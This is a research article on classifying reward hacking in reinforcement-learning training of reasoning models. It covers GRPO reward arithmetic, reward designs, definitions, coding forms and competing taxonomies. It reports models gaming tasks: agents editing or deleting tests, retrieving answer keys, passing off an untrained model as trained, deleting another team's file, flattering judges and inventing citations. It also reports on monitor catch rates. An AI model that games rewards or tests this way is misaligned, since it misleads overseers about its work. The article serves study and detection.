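# Building a taxonomy of reward exploitation in the training of reasoning models

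## How reasoning models are rewarded and how rewards are exploited

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words of them, before it answers. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score, called the reward, is a proxy for something developers want but cannot measure directly, such as sound reasoning or useful code. Reward exploitation, which most researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure. A model may pad its answer with repeated text, flatter the model that grades it, or alter the test that its code has to pass.

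A taxonomy of reward exploitation sorts documented cases into defined categories. Building one requires some knowledge of how training uses a score to change the model, because the same mechanism reinforces both honest solutions and exploits.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) applies this to text: the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

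R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a convenient example because *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives its training settings. At each training step, the engineers drew 32 questions, mostly from mathematics, programming and logic. The policy produced 16 rollouts for every question, 512 in all. A program scored each rollout, and an update adjusted the model's parameters to make rollouts that scored above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

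The rule for "above the average" comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Earlier methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the other rollouts for the same question instead. If rollout *i* receives reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout's tokens and a negative one lowers it. Suppose that a policy makes four attempts at a mathematics problem, and that a program gives 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else.

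| Rollout | Content | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound derivation, right answer | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Error in the algebra, wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | No final answer | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Lucky guess with an invented derivation, right answer | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Rollouts 1 and 4 receive the same training signal, although only rollout 1 did what the designers wanted.

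If the first rollout also fails, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The invented derivation then has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. When a share *p* of the group earns the reward, each successful rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so a single success among 16 rollouts gets +3.87. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these figures depend on the group size and on how the software computes the standard deviation. In the example, dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives +1.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same effect as a bias towards questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. The questions that nearly all get wrong matter more for exploitation. On a task that the policy cannot yet do honestly, a rollout that happens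 to find an exploit may be the only one rewarded, and it then receives the largest advantage the formula can give for that group size.

Results from training models to write code for graphics processors fit this arithmetic. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found that a weaker starting model exploited the reward and failed to learn the task. They switched to a stronger model that could earn some reward without exploiting it from the start. Because they changed the model and not the formula, the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

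Three further properties of the update bear on which exploits grow:

- If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all advantages are zero and the group teaches the policy nothing, as *RePO* (2025) notes. An exploit therefore has to turn up in some rollouts and be missing, or fail, in others before training can reinforce it.
- Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whatever it contributed; *FIPO* (2026) treats this as a main weakness of GRPO. Padding and false statements in a winning rollout become likelier along with the steps that won.
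- The original version averages the update over each rollout's tokens. With equal negative advantages, a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens thus takes a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens takes. A corrected variant called Dr. GRPO addresses a bias towards longer responses.

Training usually also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, commonly an earlier version of itself. The penalty's weight was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and Baronio and colleagues set it to zero in their initial experiments.

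Researchers dispute whether this loop amplifies exploits or only preserves those that the model produced before training. In theory, a policy that reaches the best balance between reward and drift penalty leaves the relative odds of any two equally rewarded responses unchanged, so exploits should keep their share of the rewarded responses. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this on a very small model and 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a program that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the rewarded responses. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16% after training, but the ten runs varied too much to show a clear rise. At the next higher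 learning rate, it rose steeply in all ten. This happens because all problems share the model's parameters, so a reward on one problem shifts the answers to others. The numbers may not carry over to large models, but the experiment shows that a checker's error rate alone does not determine how much exploitation training will produce.

### The parts of a reward design

The reward r_i in the formula is a single number that usually combines several components. The reward design consists of the method that scores the content, any terms for length and format, and the treatment of unfinished outputs. Each component measures a proxy for the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the common difficulty as compression, meaning that a scoring method maps many different behaviours to the same number. A valid proof and a fabricated one can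 therefore earn equal reward.

A **checker** is a program that scores an output by rule. For R1-Zero, one checker compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and another ran the model's code against test cases. The model had to put its mathematics answer in a set place, such as a box. Checkers take little compute and are consistent, but they check very little. An answer matcher does not assess the reasoning, and a test suite covers only the inputs written into it. Li and colleagues cite examples of right answers that rest on invalid reasoning and of programs that pass only the visible tests.

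**Judges.** When no rule can score an output, developers ask a language model to do it. DeepSeek did this when it selected training examples for R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Its general model, V3, compared answers with a reference and marked them correct or incorrect. A judge can assess reasoning that a checker ignores, but it can also favour an output because of features unrelated to quality. Some judges have accepted strings of non-word symbols, or a stock opening phrase with no solution after it.

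**Reward models.** A reward model is a network that developers train on preference data, usually pairs of answers with the better one labeled, to give new answers a numerical score. It learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers, including features unrelated to quality. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs and kept the better and worse answers at comparable lengths so that the model would not learn to reward length. *DeepSeek-R1* still shows a training run in which the reward from this model kept rising while performance on CodeForces, a competitive programming site, fell. This is indirect evidence of exploitation, since training on general questions could also erode programming skill. The engineers nevertheless took it seriously enough to limit preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, and they used no neural reward model for reasoning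 tasks.

**Rubrics.** A rubric breaks quality into a list of weighted criteria, and a judge marks each as met or not met. For example, a rubric for medical answers might give three points for the correct dose and two for advising a visit to a doctor. An answer that does both but adds a dangerous falsehood still earns all five points unless another criterion covers the falsehood. A model can therefore exploit gaps in the rubric as well as the judge's weaknesses.

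**Format and language terms.** DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for placing its reasoning between designated tags, and gave this reward the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. When every rollout for a question is wrong, a format reward alone determines the advantages. If one rollout in four has the tags, its advantage is +1.73. DeepSeek later added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, because the model mixed English and Chinese. The mixing stopped getting worse, but coding performance fell slightly.

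Baronio and colleagues settled on a score that gives a correct program 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect program zero. A correct program at twice the standard speed scores 2.3, and one at half the speed scores 0.8. They had also tried giving partial credit for code that compiled or ran, but the policy over-optimised for those intermediate steps and produced programs that compiled without being correct.

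**Length terms and the length limit.** Some designs subtract reward for long outputs to save computation or discourage padding. Baronio and colleagues found that such a penalty degraded their model's performance. Every design also has a hard limit on rollout length. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards, and both accuracy and response length jumped at the change. A rollout that hits the limit usually contains no final answer, so the designers must decide whether to give it zero reward, penalize it or exclude it from the update. If they exclude it, a policy can avoid the negative advantage of a wrong answer by generating text until it reaches the limit.

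### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let π and π′ be two policies and let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy, that is, its average over the rollouts it would produce. One reward function is the proxy and the other is the true reward, which expresses the intended goal. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains π and π′ such that

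J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because, if the robot switches from a policy of cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to one of cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because no increase in it can reduce the number of clean rooms. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes safe, but it is hard to tell when by inspection.

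Almost no proxy reward is unhackable once policies may act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in finite environments, a proxy is unhackable over all such policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Language models choose their tokens by probability, so in practice we should expect every reward design described above to be hackable in this sense.

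The definition by Skalse and colleagues cannot sort cases of exploitation, because it describes a relation between two reward functions, and a hackable proxy need not lead to exploitation in any actual training run. They acknowledge this and call their definition arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it: a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what an engineer can observe, since the model before training can serve as the reference. Both definitions require the true reward to fall, so they exclude a policy that never could solve a task and learns to fool the checker. Most engineers would still want to record that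 case, and how broad the definition should be remains in dispute.

### From lists to a taxonomy

For years researchers collected examples informally. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and did not need to finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

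*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gathers around 60 such examples from earlier lists and contributors. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead. In another, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, so the human evaluator believed it had grasped the object.

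Such lists established that the problem is common and varied. They cannot show how often it occurs, because contributors submit the cases that strike them and nobody records the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The lists also don't define what counts as one example. The boat race could be counted as a single case or as one of a hundred reports of agents that collect points in a loop.

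A taxonomy adds rules for these decisions. With a fixed unit and defined categories, researchers can count cases and compare one reward design with another. They can also test predictions, for instance that a policy that has learned to exploit one judge will exploit a different judge sooner than it will tamper with a test suite. Several taxonomies already exist. Wang and colleagues, for example, propose four levels of exploitation. Once the categories are defined, researchers can rank them using engineering methods such as failure mode and effects analysis.

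Labels are less useful than they seem when they aren't carefully defined. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and failure, has an entry for the boat race with fixed fields for cause, timing and intent. The entry lists the timing as "post-deployment", although OpenAI was training the agent on an internal benchmark and had not deployed it.

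## Deciding what counts as a case and recording it

The error in the boat race entry is about timing, and researchers also disagree about timing when they define "reward hacking". Some use the term only for what a model learns from its training reward. Others also apply it to a finished model that cheats on a test. Anyone who collects cases has to choose a definition first, because the two call for different evidence.

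### Two uses of the term

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives each use a name. In misspecified-reward exploitation, a model earns a high training reward through a strategy its developers would have preferred not to reward. Diagnosing it requires knowing what training rewarded, because it depends on the model, its training reward and the intended reward together. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in a prompt, for example by overwriting the functions that test its code. A transcript, the task description and an account of how the task is scored are enough to identify it.

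Many cases involve both exploitation of a training reward and task gaming, such as a policy that learns to overwrite tests because passing them earns reward, but some involve only one. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises OpenAI's explanation. The company had trained a model with a reward model meant to evoke a "Nerdy" persona, and outputs that mentioned such creatures scored higher than similar outputs that did not. This was exploitation of a training reward without task gaming, because no user had set a task with a score to cheat on. Task gaming can also occur without exploitation of a training reward. According to the survey, training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it game tasks, and so can training it with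 outcome labels that are all correct.

The essay recommends keeping "reward hacking" for cheating that a faulty training reward causes, because different causes need different remedies. Engineers who assume that every cheat comes from a faulty reward will repair their training environments and may overlook other causes, such as a general persistence that the model learned from a sound reward. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses the term for unintended solutions that training rewards, and describes models as cheating on evaluations.

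*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) includes any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task, in training or outside it, because such behaviour may undermine the oversight of deployed models. Rogero goes further and includes an image classifier trained without reinforcement learning. The classifier was meant to detect pneumonia in chest scans but partly learned to recognise hospitals where pneumonia was common. The essay rejects such a broad use of the term because almost any undesired result of training would then qualify.

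The distinction could also fail for a model that pursued reward for its own sake, since it would treat training as one more task to game. The essay's author knew of no such model, but Rogero describes an experiment from July 2026 that tested for a similar tendency. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, fine-tuned the reasoning model o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred. They then tested what it did when these preferences conflicted. The model favoured the grader, more strongly as training progressed. This is evidence of the tendency in one model, but it does not show which of that model's cheats come from a faulty reward.

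A taxonomy for training could count only exploits of a training reward, but it would lose nearly all the evidence that people outside the laboratories can collect. It is more practical to include exploits of evaluation scores too, record which kind of score each case involved, and count the two kinds separately. An evaluation case is then evidence of what a trained model does, but coders need further evidence before they attribute the behavior to its training reward.

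### An inclusion test

A report qualifies as a case if it meets three conditions:

- **Credit:** the reward rose during training, or the scoring method gave a rollout credit.
- **Shortfall:** the output did not achieve the intended goal.
- **Attribution:** the behaviour accounts for the gap between the score and the result.

Credit is relative to the reward the rollout would otherwise have received, so a policy that avoids a penalty by hitting the length limit gains credit even if its reward is zero.

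Attribution is usually the hardest condition to establish. One way is to imagine the output without the behaviour and ask whether the score would fall. METR's *MALT* (2025), a set of labelled transcripts from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes an agent that had to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The agent's script linked to the original model and presented it as the trained one. Replacing the link with the original training would make the script slow again, so the link accounts for any credit the agent earned for speed.

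Behavior can count as a case whether or not the model intended to exploit the reward, because the training update reinforces whatever earned the reward and coders can rarely establish what a model intended. The test still excludes several things that look like exploitation.

A side effect of the optimiser can look like an exploit. For example, the length bias in the original GRPO formula may make responses longer even when length does not increase the reward. Engineers can check by switching to Dr. GRPO and comparing response length and reward. If responses get shorter and the reward stays the same, the extra length was not increasing the reward and is not a case. It would count as a case if a judge had been giving padded answers higher marks.

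A plain mistake fails the attribution criterion. A program with an honest bug may pass a weak test suite and get credit despite the shortfall, but fixing the bug would not change its score. A mistake can meet the criterion when the reward has another term, such as speed. Suppose a program ignores a rare kind of input and runs at twice the standard speed, scoring 2.3 under Baronio and colleagues' speed reward. If handling that input slows it to 1.5 times the standard speed, it scores 1.8. The omission therefore adds 0.5 to the score, and training will favour it whether or not it began as an oversight.

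When a model misreads an instruction, it is doubtful whether its output falls short of the intended goal. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, identifies nine of its 154 hard problems in which the evaluator accepts only one of several valid outputs or some tests contradict the problem statement. A program that departs from the statement to pass contradictory tests may be following the only usable description of the goal. In a related case from MALT, a model tried to find a 16-bit part of an encryption key by brute force, which takes at most 65,536 guesses. This is reasonable if the task is to find the key, but it avoids the task if the point is to analyse the cipher. METR filed the run under miscellaneous behaviour. Coders should write down the intended goal before they read the output, and leave a report undecided if the instruction supports the model's reading.

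A grader bug that the model never used is not a case, because there is no behaviour to record. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise hacking from one coding problem to another. Training runs that produce no exploitation belong in the records as non-cases, because calculating the rate of exploitation requires the total number of runs.

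Failed attempts need their own entry. Rogero reports that Anthropic examined runs of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answer key. Only the two successful attempts could earn credit, so a definition that requires credit would count two cases. METR defines its reward-hacking label as attempting to bypass or ignore task constraints, so it would count all eighteen. Without the definitions, the two counts would suggest a ninefold difference in behaviour, even though they describe the same runs.

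### The unit of counting

Researchers can count cases by training run, rollout or individual rubric criterion. Suppose a policy trains for 100 steps with R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, and a judge marks every rollout against ten criteria. The policy fools the judge in 1,024 rollouts and gains three undeserved marks in each.

| Unit | Exploited | Total | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
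| Training run | 1 | 1 | 100% | Did exploitation occur in this run? |
| Rollout | 1,024 | 51,200 | 2% | How often did the policy exploit the judge? |
| Rubric criterion | 3,072 | 512,000 | 0.6% | How many of the judge's decisions were affected? |

All three rates are correct, but none of these units works well for a taxonomy. If we count rollouts, one long training run can outweigh all other evidence. The rollouts also come from policies that share most of their parameters, so they are far from independent. If we count runs, we merge different exploits that happen to occur in the same run.

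Counting by case avoids both problems, because a case is one documented pattern in one model under one reward design. If all 1,024 rollouts cite invented sources, they count as one case with a rate of 2%. If half cite invented sources and the others flatter the judge, they count as two cases with rates of 1% each. The codebook still has to give coders a rule for how similar two behaviours must be to form one pattern.

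The unit of counting matters just as much in existing collections. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the AI Incident Database at 5,499 reports but only 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026, or about four reports per incident. Multiple labels cause a similar problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports with 4,902 labels. It lists 217 incidents as reward hacking, 87 as metric spoofing and 45 as test tampering. If all three count as reward exploitation, the total is between 217 and 349, because an incident may have more than one of these labels.

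### What incident coding offers

The AI Incident Database lets researchers annotate the same incidents under several taxonomies. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the two most prominent are the AI Harm Taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which concerns technical causes.

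CSET's taxonomy counts an incident as AI harm only if an entity experienced a harm event or harm issue that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Incidents that fail this test stay in the database, and the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give counts with and without them. For example, coders found differential treatment by race in 43 incidents, of which 37 met CSET's definition of AI harm. Readers who prefer another definition can therefore recount. A collection of reward exploitation cases should likewise keep its near misses and record the condition each one failed.

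CSET's *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023) also separates what coders can observe from what they have to infer. It defines tangible harm as observable, verifiable and definitive, and distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur. The coding form has separate questions on whether developers or users were testing the system, and whether they did so in controlled or operational conditions. Coders answering those questions for the boat race would have recorded a developer's test in controlled conditions, which would have made it much harder to apply the wrong "post-deployment" label.

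Two CSET annotators independently classified each incident. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and a random selection went through a further quality check. The AI Incident Database has separate taxonomy pages for individual annotators, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. Keeping each annotator's original answers is worthwhile because an agreed answer doesn't show how much they disagreed beforehand. However, the process takes a lot of work. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, which is less than a quarter of the incidents in the database by March 2026.

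Classifying incidents under GMF is harder, because news reports seldom explain why a system failed. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe how annotators mark the relevant passages in a report, choose a label and link it to the passages that support it. Annotators also mark the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is merely likely, and write down their reasons. In the first 41 incidents, they assigned an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes per incident, or about 304 labels altogether. They marked 48.68% as known and 51.32% as potential, so without these marks readers could mistake about half the labels for near-certain ones.

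One part of the GMF procedure suits reward exploitation less well. When a report lacks technical detail, annotators consult the labels on earlier incidents with similar goals. This is sensible when they have little else to go on, but a mistaken early label can then spread to later incidents and look like a pattern. Researchers who want to test whether a category predicts anything should have coders judge each case on its own evidence before consulting similar cases.

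### A record form

These practices lead to a form that puts observations before judgements. Quan and colleagues record some of the same information for every item in their benchmark, including whether someone deliberately elicited the behaviour and who or what verified the label.

The example in the table comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to Rogero, Cursor used a model to audit attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in existing software and tests score the result.

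| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Document, and whether it is first-hand | Rogero, summarising Cursor's report of June 2026 |
| Model | Exact version and settings | Claude Opus 4.8 Max |
| Reward design | Scoring method and any other terms | Checker: the benchmark's tests |
| Training stage | Training phase and step, or "evaluation" | Evaluation; training reward unknown |
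| Behaviour | Actions, without motives | Agent retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one |
| Evidence | What someone examined, and how | An auditor model reviewed 731 attempts |
| Rate | Numerator and denominator | 63% of successful attempts; number of successes not given |
| Origin | Spontaneous or elicited, with the prompt | Probably spontaneous; prompt not given |
| Intended goal | The goal, and who stated it | Measuring the ability to solve software problems; inferred |
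| Credit | Known, potential or absent | Known |
| Shortfall | Known, potential or absent | Potential |
| Attribution | Known, potential or absent | Potential |

We know these attempts received credit because the benchmark counted them as successes. Whether they fell short depends on the goal. A user who only wants the software repaired may be content with a retrieved solution, but a researcher measuring problem-solving ability learns little from it.

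It is uncertain how many successes to attribute to retrieval, because the model might have solved some of the problems without help. A second trial without access to the solutions would clarify this. For example, if 400 of the 731 attempts succeeded, retrieval would have occurred in 252 of them, or 34% of all attempts. If the model could solve 100 of those 252 problems on its own, retrieval would account for only 152 successes.

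The origin field needs more than a yes or no. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them could see a teammate's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Nobody had told either group to cheat, so coders might call both results spontaneous, but the second depends heavily on an example the experimenter supplied. The form should therefore record the instructions and any earlier examples the model saw.

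### What different sources can show

Training reports from the laboratories are normally the only sources that can establish exploitation in the narrow sense, because they can show the reward, the stage of training and the change in behaviour together. DeepSeek, for example, published a curve showing reward rising as programming performance fell. However, developers choose what to publish, and sometimes they do not know what their models are doing. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training, which the company discovered only when the system crashed.

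System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, mostly describe finished models. They help identify versions and test conditions, but a high score they report may be partly the result of exploitation. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives an example from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% and called the benchmark saturated, without an audit for cheating.

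Outside evaluators can read transcripts and are free to publish unwelcome results, but they seldom know what reward the model was trained on. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, one of METR's test suites. This is strong evidence about those tasks, but it doesn't show how often the model cheats elsewhere or whether its training rewarded cheating.

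MALT is the most useful of METR's publications for building a taxonomy, because it documents how METR found and checked its examples. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and found 1,014 benign runs and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. METR had produced 1,505 of the latter by prompting models, mainly to imitate deliberate underperformance. Only 103 transcripts show unprompted reward hacking.

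METR warns against dividing the 103 confirmed cases of unprompted reward hacking by the 10,919 transcripts to get a rate of 0.9%, because staff chose which runs to review partly by looking for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack". The remaining 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign, but an estimated 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong. That is nearly five times the number of confirmed cases, although many of the errors may concern other behaviours.

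In the prompted transcripts, models often mentioned in their reasoning that they had been told to misbehave, so METR used a second model to delete those remarks. A coder who reads only the edited text could easily mistake elicited behaviour for spontaneous behaviour, and therefore has to use the experiment's documentation to determine the origin of a case.

Prompted and synthetic datasets are good for testing definitions, since their makers know which behaviour they asked for, but they are poor evidence of how often exploitation occurs. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* criticises tests built on contradictory tasks for measuring whether models can exploit bad specifications, not whether they do so on realistic work. It also reports exploitation on ordinary, difficult code-optimisation tasks, which supports using realistic tasks. Synthetic tasks are still useful because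 a controlled contradiction can isolate a cause that would be hard to identify in a large software project.

User reports cover situations that nobody thought to test. Reward Hacking in the Wild collects such reports from GitHub issues and public forums and uses a language model to label them. The site describes its contents as reports, not verified events. It does not count the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the collection can suggest new categories but cannot show how often each one occurs.

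The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, comes closer to a common measure. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives every model the same 25 scenarios, set in 11 environments, and repeats each variant five times. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

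An average like this can be used to compare models on the same test, but it reveals little about types of exploitation. A model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 8.0%, the same as a model that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. A taxonomist would record the first as having two specific weaknesses and the second as having a general tendency to cheat.

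Gray Swan's definition is also broader than the inclusion test. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. If the scoring method measured only free space, the deletion meets all three conditions of the inclusion test. If it also checked that needed files survived, the agent did harm but earned no credit. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from recoding the runs.

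### Selective reporting and missing denominators

The measured rate of cheating on Cybench depends heavily on who audits the attempts and which total they divide by. Kouremetis cites an audit by NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of the benchmark's logs, and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis then ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts, and audited all 1,518 attempts individually. With the baseline prompt, models passed in 41.5% of attempts, but passed without cheating in 26.1%. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4% of baseline attempts, or 37.1% of baseline passes.

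The last figure is more than a hundred times NIST's, but the two have different denominators. With all attempts as the denominator, the ratio is about fifty to one. The models and auditing methods also differed, so we cannot say how much of the remaining gap reflects a real increase in cheating. The prompt also matters. Kouremetis reports that the propensity to cheat, a separate measure, fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, although four models cheated more.

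Search methods create a further bias. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. An auditor who searched only for such rationales would miss the other 28%, and would probably miss some kinds of exploit more often than others. A model can pad an answer, for example, without writing out a plan that a keyword search could find.

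Automated monitors find more but need human checking when exploitation is rare. In METR's tests, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs with problem behaviour and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. If 100 of 10,000 runs contain exploitation, a monitor that catches 85 of them will also flag 495 benign runs, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. A source that reports alarms as cases will then give a rate of 5.8% when the true rate is 1%. The evidence field should therefore show whether a person confirmed the finding.

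Striking exploits are more likely to be published, and the early lists favoured them too, so EleutherAI's account of its difficulties in producing reward hacking is valuable. A report of no exploitation should also state how many rollouts were checked. If an auditor finds no exploitation in n independent rollouts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n. Even if the auditor never misses a case, 300 clean rollouts are compatible with a rate of up to 1%. At R1-Zero's scale of 512 rollouts per training step, a 1% rate would mean about five exploits per step.

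## Choosing the categories and writing the codebook

Once researchers have a collection of cases, they need categories to sort them into and a codebook that tells coders how to apply them. Several groups have published categories for reward exploitation, but a case that sits neatly in one scheme can fit three classes of another, or none. Three examples show the difficulty:

- **The letter.** A model has to write a recommendation letter, and the score partly counts positive words. The model fills the letter with superlatives instead of evidence. The example comes from School of Reward Hacks, one of eleven datasets that Quan and colleagues merged into their benchmark, RH-Detect.
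- **The court case.** An answer to a tenant's legal question cites an invented court decision. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, had a language model write such answers in order to test reward models.
- **The missing check.** Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In Countdown-Code, another of the merged datasets, a model can edit the test file as well as its own solution, and it deletes the check on which numbers it used.

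The court case counts as exploitation only if a scorer rewards it. In 41 of 62 pairs, the smallest reward model that Liu and colleagues tested scored the answer with invented sources at least as high as the sound one.

### What the existing schemes sort by

Wang and colleagues sort cases by where the exploitation occurs. At the feature level, a policy amplifies surface traits such as length or politeness. At the representation level, it imitates sound work without doing it, for example by inventing a chain of reasoning for a guessed answer. At the evaluator level, it manipulates the judge or reward model, and at the environment level, it changes tests, logs or tools.

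*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) also starts from what the model exploits, but only for programming. Its dataset, TRACE, has four targets: evaluation infrastructure, properties of the solution code, sources of information and the runtime system. These are divided into 10 groups and 54 subcategories.

Quan and colleagues sort reward exploitation by behaviour into six categories: output style gaming, sycophancy, evaluation gaming, environment exploitation, reward tampering and deception. Liu and colleagues use five categories and 13 subcategories to classify flawed answers that a reward model might prefer, mostly in law, policy and compliance.

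The oldest of the five schemes comes from work on games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses six classes from earlier research. One is wireheading, in which an agent modifies how it receives or processes its own reward.

| Scheme | Sorts cases by | Letter | Court case | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
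| Wang and colleagues | Place of exploitation | Feature level | Feature, representation or evaluator level | Environment level |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Target, then technique | Outside scope | Outside scope | Test modification; three subcategories fit |
| Quan and colleagues | Behaviour | Output style gaming | Style gaming, evaluation gaming or deception | Reward tampering |
| Liu and colleagues | Flaw in the answer | Nearest is legalese padding | Made-up sources | No place |
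| Shihab and colleagues | Mixed | Specification gaming or proxy optimisation | Specification gaming or proxy optimisation | Reward tampering or wireheading |

Quan and colleagues labelled the letter and the missing check, and Liu and colleagues labelled the court case. The labels for the other entries are based on the published definitions, and another reader might label some of them differently.

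The court case is the hardest to place. An invented citation is a surface sign of authority, a fabricated justification and a blind spot of the reward model, so it fits three of the four levels that Wang and colleagues define. Sycophancy is also hard to place in their survey. They list it at the feature level in their overview, but in their discussion they separate phrases of agreement from "representation-level sycophancy", in which a model builds arguments for the user's belief and suppresses the counterevidence.

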